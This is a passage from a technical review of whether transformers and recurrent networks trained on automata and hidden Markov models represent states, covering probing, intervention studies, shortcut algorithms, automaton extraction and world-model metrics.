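Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle shifted towards the A corner, and each of the other letters does the same for its own corner. Repeating this produces small copies of the pattern inside larger ones, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

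### Three states in the source, infinitely many in the predictor

The Mess3 process has three states, but an optimal predictor of its symbols needs infinitely many. Runs of As are enough to show this. Each further A makes state A slightly more probable, so runs of different lengths lead to different beliefs. Different beliefs give different probabilities for the next symbol, so these runs are not future-equivalent, if we extend that term to mean having the same probabilities for every continuation.

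A language model that predicts text well need not be a finite-state machine, even if a finite-state machine generated the text. It can be one if only finitely many beliefs are possible. An observer who knows that the modulo-three machine starts in R0 and sees every input is always certain of the remainder, so only three beliefs ever occur. Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has five states but 36 possible belief states.

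### Finding the fractal

Their transformers had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten symbols. For each input they calculated the correct belief b and used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c for which

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the residual-stream vector. For Mess3 they used the vector after the last layer. When they plotted the mapped vectors, the fractal appeared in the triangle, in close agreement with the theory.

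A map from 64 dimensions down to two might produce a pattern by accident, so several checks tested for this. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs keeps the fractal as a target but breaks its link with the text, and the regression then sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became clearer during training.

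No single layer of the RRXOR network contained the beliefs in linear form; they appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers. This makes sense because some of the 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in what they predict later. The final layer needs only the next prediction, so the network can drop the other distinctions by then. The distances between the represented beliefs show that the network had kept information about later symbols. They matched the true distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

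A hand-built transformer solves RRXOR perfectly without this linear form, so optimal prediction does not require it. Shai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out its updates. Three studies from 2026 examine more closely the difference between finding a state and showing that the network uses it, all on tasks where the researchers knew the correct state.

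### Four discrete states under three levels of noise

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) asked when a transformer trained on an HMM can be described by a small number of discrete states. The figures here come from a later revision, which replaced the experiments and main results of the first version, released in May 2026.

His three HMMs each have four states and six symbols. They share the same transition probabilities but differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. For example, the first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. He trained five two-layer transformers on each version. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction loss (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

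X tested two kinds of state. One was the exact belief state, which he read with a linear probe. The other was a discrete state, which he found by sorting the residual-stream vectors into four clusters with k-means and matching each cluster to a state of the HMM. He counted the moves between clusters on new sequences and compared them with the true transition probabilities. He then replaced the vector at one position with the average vector of a chosen cluster, and compared the network's prediction with the correct prediction for that state.

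All the figures in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Lower is better, and zero means the two are the same.

| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief probe, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Belief probe, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Belief probe, last four symbols only | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
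| Transitions, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transitions, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transitions, random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Prediction with no edit | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Prediction after writing in the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Prediction after writing in a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

The belief probe gives no evidence that training produced a representation of beliefs. It reached an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 in the three versions, but it did about as well on untrained networks, and better when given only the last four symbols, without a network.

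The edits are more informative. In the easy and medium versions, writing in the right state brought the prediction much closer to the correct one, but writing in a wrong state did not. In the hard version, the choice of state hardly mattered, although the probe still had an R² of 0.777. The probe could recover the beliefs there, but the network did not use the four clusters as states.

He also swapped in vectors from other sequences, which avoids feeding the network an average it might never produce itself. A vector from a different cluster changed the prediction more than one from the same cluster did. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium and 0.002 in the hard.

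The medium version gives the best evidence for discrete states, because training also improved the recovered transitions. In the easy version, the untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one, probably because a single symbol carries so much information about the state. The edits there may have worked by replacing the network's record of the last symbol. Even in the easy version, the clusters were not complete states, because the previous cluster helped predict the next one even when the current cluster was known. The current cluster improved the prediction by 0.104 nats, and adding the previous cluster improved it by another 0.011.

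Any probe is also limited in how well it can identify the HMM's actual state. An observer with the exact beliefs would guess the state correctly only 55.7% of the time in the easy version and 38.0% in the hard one. A linear probe was correct 55.1% and 37.0% of the time. Someone who didn't know the limit would mistake these scores for failure, which is a good reason to probe for beliefs when the text doesn't determine the state.

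### Beliefs in pretrained language models

These transformers were small and were trained on only one process. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (July 2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues studied ordinary language models with no extra training. They gave 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters long sequences from 75 HMMs, so each model had to work out the pattern from the prompt. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer.

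For the internal tests they mainly used Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They reduced each vector to the directions in which the vectors varied most and trained a linear probe on those. On an HMM with three states, 243 directions were enough to read the correct belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. The triangle showed a noisy version of the kind of fractal Shai and colleagues had found.

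To test whether the model used the belief, Dai and colleagues took pairs of sequences with different most probable states. They ran the model on one sequence and inserted information from the other at a single layer and position, in three ways:

- replace the whole residual-stream vector
- replace only its eight main directions
- make the smallest change that causes the probe to read the other belief

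They then checked whether the model's top prediction became the one that the other belief implied.

All three edits redirected the model's predictions for both kinds of HMM. In one kind, the latest symbol almost identifies the state. In the other, symbols are noisy and the state changes slowly, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols. For this noisy HMM, the edits worked only in later layers. In the first three layers, the probe could already recover the belief, but even replacing the whole vector had no effect on the predictions.

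A likely reason is that later layers collect the evidence again from earlier positions. When the researchers left the current position alone and replaced the vectors at the four to six positions before it, this often transferred the other sequence's belief. Replacing only the vector just before it did very little.

The gap was wider in another model, OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly even though a probe recovered the correct belief from its activations with a high R². Inserting the other sequence's vector did not redirect its predictions, even when the researchers replaced the whole vector.

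Dai and colleagues also probed for the predictions of simpler methods. A bigram predictor, which uses only the latest symbol, was easy to read in both kinds of HMM, but editing it had almost no effect in the noisy one. Edits based on a method that adds up learned weights for each of the last four symbols were the most effective. The researchers conclude that these models approximate the belief from a limited window of recent symbols rather than carrying out optimal inference.

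This fits X's finding that four symbols were enough to estimate the beliefs in his HMMs. A probe can find something close to a belief state in a network that never updates one. Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state HMM, and it learned almost exactly the best linear weighting of the last eight symbols.

The comparison between methods needs some caution, though. For the window method, the researchers inserted its scores for the next symbol, and Qwen's later layers already represent the model's coming answer. An edit there may change the answer directly without changing any state behind it. To show that the state changed, the edit would have to change later predictions in the right way, not just the next one.

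### A task solved without the expected state

The third study found no readable state in the first place. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, published in August, used an arithmetic task with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15. The task has two intermediate values and an answer y:

- z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16
- z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16
- y = z₃ mod 8

Belay trained three four-layer transformers of about 540,000 parameters to give the answer, without showing them z₂ or z₃. All three were right on all 4,096 new inputs. He then used linear probes to look for z₂ in one of them, at five token positions after each layer. He had decided in advance how accurate a probe had to be before he would edit the state.

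| What the probe had to read | Best accuracy | Chance | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂, 16 values | 23.80% | 6.25% | 70% |
| z₂ mod 8, 8 values | 45.54% | 12.5% | 90% |
| Which of two values of z₂ with the same effect on the answer | 50.39% | 50% | 75% |

None of the 20 places met the requirements, so Belay made no edits and did not examine the other two networks. The study therefore has no causal result to compare with the probe. Belay stresses that the finding covers only one network, these 20 places and linear probes.

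The arithmetic explains part of the failure. Adding 8 to z₂ adds 40 to 5z₂, and 40 is a multiple of 8, so the answer stays the same. The values z₂ and z₂ + 8 are therefore future-equivalent with respect to the answer, and training only on answers does not reward a network for distinguishing them. We would expect a result like 50.39% if the network does not distinguish them.

The network doesn't need z₂ mod 8 either. It could add 5a, 5b, 5c and d in any order and never form a + b + c. In a separate experiment, Belay built transformers that could reach the answer only through z₂ and z₃, and trained them on those values. In every test, changing z₂ in these transformers changed z₃ as predicted. One network can therefore use these intermediate states to do the task, while another might not.

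The probes also can't show that the information was absent. Anyone who has the answer and d can recover the smaller value, because

z₂ mod 8 = 5(y − d) mod 8

The network computes y and receives d as input, and together these determine z₂ mod 8. A linear probe may fail to find z₂ mod 8 simply because the probe can't compute the modular arithmetic, just as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT couldn't convert "mine" to "black".

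## Does a transformer step through an automaton's states or reach the answer another way?

A transformer that computed each state from the previous one would need a new layer for every symbol, so a 12-layer network that correctly tracks a state machine over 100 symbols can't be going through the states one symbol at a time.

### Counting instead of stepping

For the modulo-three machine, one attention head and one feedforward network are enough in principle:

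1. Represent each 0 by +1 and each 1 by −1.
2. At the last position, attend equally to every position. This gives the average (n₀ − n₁)/T, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of 0s and 1s and T is the length of the string.
3. Multiply by T to get the difference, and have the feedforward network look up its remainder modulo three.

On the string 01101, the average is −0.2, the difference is −1 and the remainder is 2, so the network rejects. The three-state machine also ends in R2, but it passes through four intermediate states that the counting network never computes. If the network has to answer at every position, it computes a separate average at each one without using its previous answer.

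This method gets harder as strings get longer. Changing a 0 to a 1 changes the difference by two, so the possible averages over T symbols are 2/T apart. The gap is 0.02 for 100 symbols and 0.00002 for 100,000, so a network that stores numbers with fixed precision eventually can't distinguish neighbouring averages. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reviews proofs that a transformer with standard attention and fixed precision can't count modulo three on strings of every length. It also proves that an idealised transformer can, if its precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

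The lookup is also a problem, because the remainder keeps cycling through 0, 1, 2 as the difference grows, and an ordinary feedforward network has to learn each part of this pattern separately. A million random strings of 100 symbols are unlikely to include one with a difference above 50, so training on them gives no reason to expect the right answer for a string of 90 zeros and 10 ones, where the difference is 80.

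*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) reports this weakness in transformers trained to track whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. The training strings averaged equal numbers of 0s and 1s. When the researchers changed the proportions, accuracy fell, and the networks did poorly on numbers of 1s that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than the training ones. An LSTM, a recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. A network that toggles one bit at each 1 would not be affected by how many 1s came before, so these failures suggest that the transformers were counting.

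### Composing the transitions in pairs

Counting works for the modulo-three machine because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. When order matters, Liu and colleagues use a more general method that treats each symbol as a function from states to states. In a turnstile, a coin sends both states to "unlocked" and a push sends both to "locked". The combined function for a coin followed by a push therefore gives "locked", whatever state the turnstile started in.

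Functions can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. A transformer can therefore combine neighbouring symbols in one layer, neighbouring pairs in the next, and so on. In the modulo-three machine, every such function adds 0, 1 or 2 to the remainder. A 0 adds 1, and a 1 adds 2, which is the same as subtracting 1. The tree for the string 00101111 has three levels above the input:

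| Level | Blocks | What each block adds to the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1 | 00, 10, 11, 11 | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0010, 1111 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 00101111 | 1 |

Adding 1 to the starting state R0 gives R1, so the machine rejects. Counting directly gives the same result, since three 0s minus five 1s is −2, which has remainder 1. The state after four symbols can be read from the block 0010, but the states after three, five, six and seven symbols appear nowhere in the tree. The network can compute the effect of 1111 at the same time as that of 0010 because the effect of 1111 doesn't depend on the state in which the first half ends.

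Each doubling of the string adds one level, so 100 symbols need seven levels and 64,000 need 16. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on T symbols this way, with a number of layers proportional to log T. The vectors must have a length proportional to the number of states, and the feedforward layers must have a width proportional to the square of that number. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. They look for shortcuts of moderate width, because a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every string.

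A transformer can simulate some machines with a fixed number of layers, however long the string. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks state machines down into simple parts. For the class that Liu and colleagues call solvable, these parts are counters modulo some number and memory units that hold the last value written. Attention can simulate the counters by averaging and the memory units by looking up the last write. The depth then depends on the number of states and not on the string length T. Finding a counter's remainder still takes more feedforward units as T grows, unless the units use a periodic function such as a sine.

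The usual example of a machine outside this class tracks the order of five objects as someone rearranges them. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate it on inputs of every length unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ have the same power, which most researchers doubt.

These proofs show that shortcuts exist but leave open whether training finds them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state at every position. For each machine, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, even for rearrangements of five objects. They also trained a transformer on a counter modulo four, with labels that showed only whether the remainder was zero. It reached 99.9% accuracy on this task, which is close to the modulo-three task.

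"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" investigates the mechanism in only a few networks. In one machine, each symbol moves a marker left or right along a row of squares unless a wall blocks it. The shortcut finds the marker's most recent visit to a wall and works out its position from the moves since then. A trained network had attention heads that picked out the latest visits to the left and right walls, as this method requires. So a network can work out a machine's current state from only a few of its earlier states.

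### How trained transformers track rearrangements

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines the internals of transformers that track the order of three or five objects. The three-object task contains the modulo-three machine. If a 0 moves every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front, and a 1 reverses that move, the objects have only three possible orders. If two objects can also swap places, there are six possible orders, and the result depends on the sequence of moves.

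The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and used 90% of them for training. For most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and trained it to give the correct order after every rearrangement. They worked out in advance what a linear probe should find if the network used each of four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Share of the T states that a probe can read after layer l |
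|---|---|
| Step by step | l/T |
| Fully parallel | all of them, after a fixed number of layers |
| Pairwise composition | 2ˡ/T |
| Parity first, then pairwise composition | 2ˡ/T for the full state, but parity is readable everywhere after a few layers |

The parity of an order is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. After six layers, a probe could read 6 of the 100 states in a step-by-step network but 64 in a pairwise one.

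They also tested which positions the network was using. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original vectors for the first few positions at one layer. This should bring back the original answer only if those positions still hold the information about the first rearrangement. In a pairwise network, that information moves about twice as far along the sequence with each layer.

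Every network they analysed in detail fitted one of the last two rows of the table. Some used pairwise composition for the whole state, while others worked out the parity in the early layers and composed the rest in pairs. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking, and no fully parallel networks even for three objects, where a fixed-depth algorithm exists.

The attention patterns supported this division. In one parity-first network for three objects, the clearest parity head attended significantly more to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a fully pairwise network, no head did so at more than 3% of lengths. Attention in the pairwise networks also formed a rough tree with extra branches, in which later layers attended to positions further back.

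Both kinds of network can learn the training task, so you can't tell from their answers at the training lengths which algorithm they use. They differ on longer sequences, where the parity-first networks kept getting the parity right after they had started to get the order wrong. The pairwise networks generally stayed accurate at greater lengths than the parity-first networks, but they also failed beyond a certain length.

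Small differences in training, sometimes only in the order of the data, could decide which algorithm a network learned. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the pairwise algorithm, while those trained from scratch usually learned the parity-first algorithm. Training a pretrained model on parity before the main task consistently switched it to the parity-first algorithm.

Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a network that uses the matching algorithm must show these patterns, but a network could also show them for other reasons. The evidence against step-by-step tracking is therefore stronger than the evidence for the details of either tree.

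### Networks that carry a state forward

Linear recurrent networks do pass a state from one symbol to the next. They update it by

Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where H is a matrix of numbers and the current input xₜ determines A and B. Two linear updates in a row make another linear update, so software can combine the updates for a whole training sequence in parallel, much as in the pairwise tree.

DeltaNet, one such network, uses A = I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β is a number that the network computes for each input. Suppose H holds two numbers and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the update swaps the numbers. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. The original DeltaNet allows β only between 0 and 1. A later version extends the range to 2, which makes exact swaps possible.

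*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions with a transformer. It turned the rearrangement task into Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. Each network had about 280 million parameters and was trained to predict the next token on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands, with a print statement after every one to eight commands.

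The researchers then tested the networks on sessions of 128 commands with a print statement every 16. Only the DeltaNet with the extended range tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The transformer did not learn the task.

They also found that this DeltaNet did its tracking in one head in layer 12, which consistently set β close to 2. Limiting β in that head to the original range greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect. A transformer that composes blocks across many positions may have no single part to test in this way.

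The transformers in the 2025 study did learn to track five objects, but their training was easier because they received the full order after every rearrangement and had 900,000 sequences. Siems and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped only two variables, its accuracy fell as the print statements became less frequent. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that transformers could likewise fail to find a good solution when some of the states were hidden during training, while an LSTM still learned the task.

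*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests which kinds of update cause the trouble. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four kinds of task:

- variables that never change after they are first set
- variables that can receive new constant values
- variables that can increase by a given amount, modulo some number
- variables that can swap values with each other

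The modulo-three machine belongs to the third kind. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers did not generalise reliably to the longest sequences on any of the first three tasks, though one type stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. They did not fully learn the swapping task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a newer relative of DeltaNet, generalised perfectly on the first three tasks. It also learned the swapping task perfectly at the training lengths, and the version with the extended range stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

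The restricted version's success on the third task was surprising because an earlier theorem had ruled out even counting modulo two with β limited to 1. That theorem assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that a restricted network can do it with the help of rounding, but this doesn't show that the trained networks work that way.

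Scale and general training had not solved the problem by 2026. Four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the first two tasks. On the last two, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Linear recurrent networks have a different weakness when the updates are uncertain. If a program swaps two variables with probability ½ and then prints a value that rules out the swap, an observer's belief should return to certainty. This requires dividing the remaining probability by its total, which a linear update can't do. Siems and colleagues show that the stored probability can halve on every round until it is too small for the computer to represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, this would take about 150 rounds.

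### Writing the state down

A transformer that generates text can also carry a state forward by writing it out. For the modulo-three machine, it could write R1, R0, R2 and so on, one state for each input symbol. It can then look up each new state in a six-entry table, using only the last state it wrote and the next input symbol. The number of layers no longer limits the number of steps, because the transformer runs through all its layers again for each new token.

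Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this on two tasks, computing the parity of the 1s and matching brackets. They also made attention favour recent tokens, so that the network would rely on the last state it wrote instead of going back to count the input. These networks stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences, and on parity they also handled strings with unusual proportions of 1s. The transformers that answered directly had failed in both situations.

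In such a network, the state map is as simple as for a circuit, since the state appears in the text. The analyst still has to check that the network uses what it writes, by changing a written R1 to R2 and seeing whether every later state follows from R2. If the later states stay the same, the network is getting them from the input some other way.

The print statements in the Python sessions have a similar effect. Siems and colleagues made them reveal only part of the state, because a full printout would let the network ignore every earlier command. The fine-tuned Qwen model did better when print statements were frequent and it had fewer updates to work out between them.

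### What an automaton extracted from a transformer describes

The query-based methods developed for recurrent networks can also extract an automaton from a transformer. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the method of Weiss and colleagues, which combines L* with a partition of the hidden states. It uses the transformer's final vector, just before it becomes an output, in place of the hidden state. It also extends L* to Moore machines so that outputs can have more than two values.

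They trained three one-layer transformers on each of seven small regular languages, using 10,000 strings of 32 symbols per language. For five of the languages, the method recovered the correct machine from all three networks, usually in less than a third of a second. For the language of strings that start with a 1, it succeeded with two of the three.

It also recovered the correct two-state machine from two of the three networks trained on parity, but those transformers had not learned parity. On test strings of 100 symbols, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and their accuracy over the last ten positions was no better than chance. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of those positions. The search for counterexamples seems not to have gone beyond short strings, where the transformers were still right.

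Extraction was more revealing when the researchers trained the transformers only on strings in the language. One language contains only strings of 1s, so its machine needs a rejecting state that it enters after the first 0 and never leaves. The transformers never saw a 0 in training, and the machines extracted from them had no such state. These machines did not recognize the intended language, but they matched the transformers on every test prediction, so they were correct descriptions of what the transformers had learned.

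Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, took a less direct route. They trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer called BERT, then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network. On the modulo-three language, the results were poor at every stage:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BERT and the language | 50.2% |
| Recurrent network and BERT | 52.9% |
| Extracted DFA and BERT | 76.0% |

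BERT had learned nothing useful about the language from its training set of only about a thousand strings, each with one label. Zhang and colleagues may be too generous in treating 76% agreement as a partial success because random guessing would give 50%. If BERT gave the same answer to 76% of the strings, a DFA with one state could agree with it just as often. On parity, the extracted DFA agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings although BERT was right only half the time, as would happen if BERT gave nearly every string the same answer.

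For some languages that BERT learned imperfectly, the extracted DFAs had around 30 states. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT had memorised particular sequences. But L* can also add many states when a network makes scattered mistakes, so a large DFA isn't enough to show memorisation. Adriaensen and Maene also object to the use of an intermediate recurrent network, because the extracted DFA's states then correspond to regions in that network rather than in the transformer.

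The states in Adriaensen and Maene's automaton correspond to regions of the transformer's final vectors. An arrow from R1 to R2 on input 0 means only that if a string's final vector lies in the R1 region, the final vector for the same string with a 0 added lies in the R2 region. In a recurrent network, an arrow stands for a step from one hidden vector to the next, but a transformer doesn't take its final vector as input for the next symbol. Adriaensen and Maene therefore describe the transformer as computing a generalised transition function, which maps the whole string directly to the state at its end.

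An analyst could extract the same three-state machine from a transformer that counts 0s and 1s, one that composes blocks in pairs, and one with enough layers to go step by step. The machine would predict their answers equally well on the strings they handle correctly. To find out which method a network uses, the analyst has to look at what it computes before the final vector.

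## What separates a faithful state model from one that only predicts well?

A state table can predict a system's answers correctly without describing what happens inside it. Four tests make increasing demands on the table:

- output test: the table and the system give the same outputs on a sample of inputs
- grouping test: the system treats two histories alike in every continuation exactly when the table puts them in the same state
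- transition test: under a fixed state map, the system's internal configurations follow the table's transitions
- intervention test: changing the system's internal state changes its later outputs as the table predicts

### Four tests on the modulo-three machine

A recogniser that rejects every string is right whenever the remainder is not 0. Among random strings of length T, the share with remainder 0 is

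1/3 + (2/3)(−1/2)ᵀ

By ten symbols this is within 0.001 of a third, so the recogniser scores about 67% on long random strings, even though it has only one state and no memory.

A perfect score on the output test doesn't guarantee the right grouping either. Suppose a recogniser follows the modulo-three rule on strings of up to 20 symbols and rejects anything longer. It makes no mistakes on a sample of 20-symbol strings. A string of twenty 1s and the string 0 both have remainder 1, so adding a 1 to either should lead to acceptance. But the recogniser accepts 01 and rejects the string of twenty-one 1s, so it separates two histories that belong in the same group.

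A transformer that recounts the symbols at every position can pass the grouping test and fail the transition test. Suppose its final vector holds only the answer, accept or reject, and the analyst takes this vector as the state. The strings 0 and 1 then share a state, because the transformer rejects both. Adding a 0 gives 00, which it rejects, and 10, which it accepts, so one state has two successors on the same symbol. The analyst could avoid this with a map that computes the remainder from the whole input, but the state would then come from the map's counting rather than the transformer's.

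The last gap can arise in a chip with two copies of the modulo-three circuit, where both receive the input but only one drives the output. An analyst who finds the idle copy can read a state from it that follows every transition and matches every output. Suppose the analyst changes the idle copy from 01 to 10, the code for R2, after the chip has read a 0. The table predicts that another 0 will lead to acceptance, but the chip rejects because the copy in use has moved from R1 to R2. The two copies always hold the same state in normal operation, so ordinary runs can't show which one drives the output.

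### Checking states from outputs alone

An analyst can run the grouping test without looking inside a network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed metrics for networks that generate sequences one token at a time. They assume that a DFA determines which sequences are valid. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold of 0.01.

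The compression metric takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise.

The distinction metrics compare two histories that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are valid after the first history but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that correctly separate the states.

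On the modulo-three language, a compression test might compare 0 with 11, which leave the same remainder. A distinction test might compare 0 with 1, which can be told apart by appending 1 to each. A recogniser that rejects every string would score perfectly on compression but have zero recall on distinctions, so an analyst needs both metrics.

The usual alternative is to check whether the network's top prediction is a legal next token. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the DFA if it accepts exactly the right next tokens after every history. But a network can be nearly right about next tokens without coming close to recovering the DFA. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a network that stores nothing about the board and always gives the seven columns equal probability proposes legal moves in over 99% of positions,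 because few positions have a full column.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested their metrics on transformers that predict a taxi's turns. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, but not the map. Each state pairs the current intersection with the destination, so the DFA has about 21 million states.

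They generated routes in three ways: shortest paths, shortest paths with altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. The resulting networks scored as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
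| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path network found a true shortest path for 97% of new origin–destination pairs, but it usually treated two routes to the same state differently. When the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with random legal ones, it completed no valid routes, while the random-walk network still completed 74%.

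Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's underlying map was incoherent.

Some networks score well on these metrics. The Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction metrics. A network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression.

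A network can handle most continuations correctly and still get a low compression score, because a pair fails if any one of its 30 continuations fails. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail, and the score would be about 0.50.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained new transformers on the random-walk routes for six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary training gave a compression score of 0.65. They then added an objective that rewards the transformer when a small network can predict its next final vector from the current one and the next token, which encourages the consistent transitions that the transition test measures. This raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85% to 95%. Another objective,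 JTP, gave a compression score of only 0.32. All these networks scored 100% on legal next turns, so the differences between them did not show up on that test.

### A map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) recorded the random-walk network's residual-stream vectors at each intersection. They averaged the vectors for each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. At layer 18, comparing a vector with the averages identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides.

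In one test of transitions, researchers added an intersection's direction to the residual stream, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

For the intervention test, they placed the taxi one move from its goal, then replaced its encoded position with another intersection one move from the same goal, which changed the correct next move. The network chose the new correct move in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they added a random intersection's direction and none without an edit.

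These results are consistent with a compression score below 1. Compression would have to be 1 if the transition condition held exactly and the outputs always matched, but both hold only approximately, and the tests used different routes. In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had the correct intersection at the end of both histories in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 pairs that failed later, in the continuations.

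The continuations often took the taxi far from its goal after many moves, which rarely happened in training, and the signal for the current intersection weakened in those cases. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so a weak signal lets the wrong intersection influence the next move. Moving the goal farther away while keeping the starting routes the same lowered compression from 0.983 to 0.167. Strengthening the correct signal throughout the test raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, which supports this explanation, though many failures remained.

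The evidence for the internal map has limits too. The position edit tested only one move, so it doesn't show that the network would follow a changed position through a long route. The transition test also ranked some other intersection first for almost a quarter of streets.

Confusing two intersections often does no immediate harm, because the network's next move is still legal if both intersections have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal next moves and found that 91% of intersections had a direction closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. Similarly, in the modulo-three machine, confusing R1 with R2 leaves the present answer unchanged but can make the next one wrong.

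Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found similar groupings when networks learned new tasks. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that uses the state should make the same prediction for histories that lead to the same state, and often different predictions for histories that lead to different states.

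In one task, a marker moved along five squares, and every network had learned to predict its legal moves perfectly. But the transformer scored 0.483 for consistency within states and 0.677 for distinguishing between them, while an LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921. The networks were especially likely to give the same prediction for different states with the same legal moves. Similarly, an Othello network fine-tuned to predict the board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. These tests measure what a network learns during fine-tuning, so a low score doesn't prove that it had no state representation beforehand.

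### Putnam's rock

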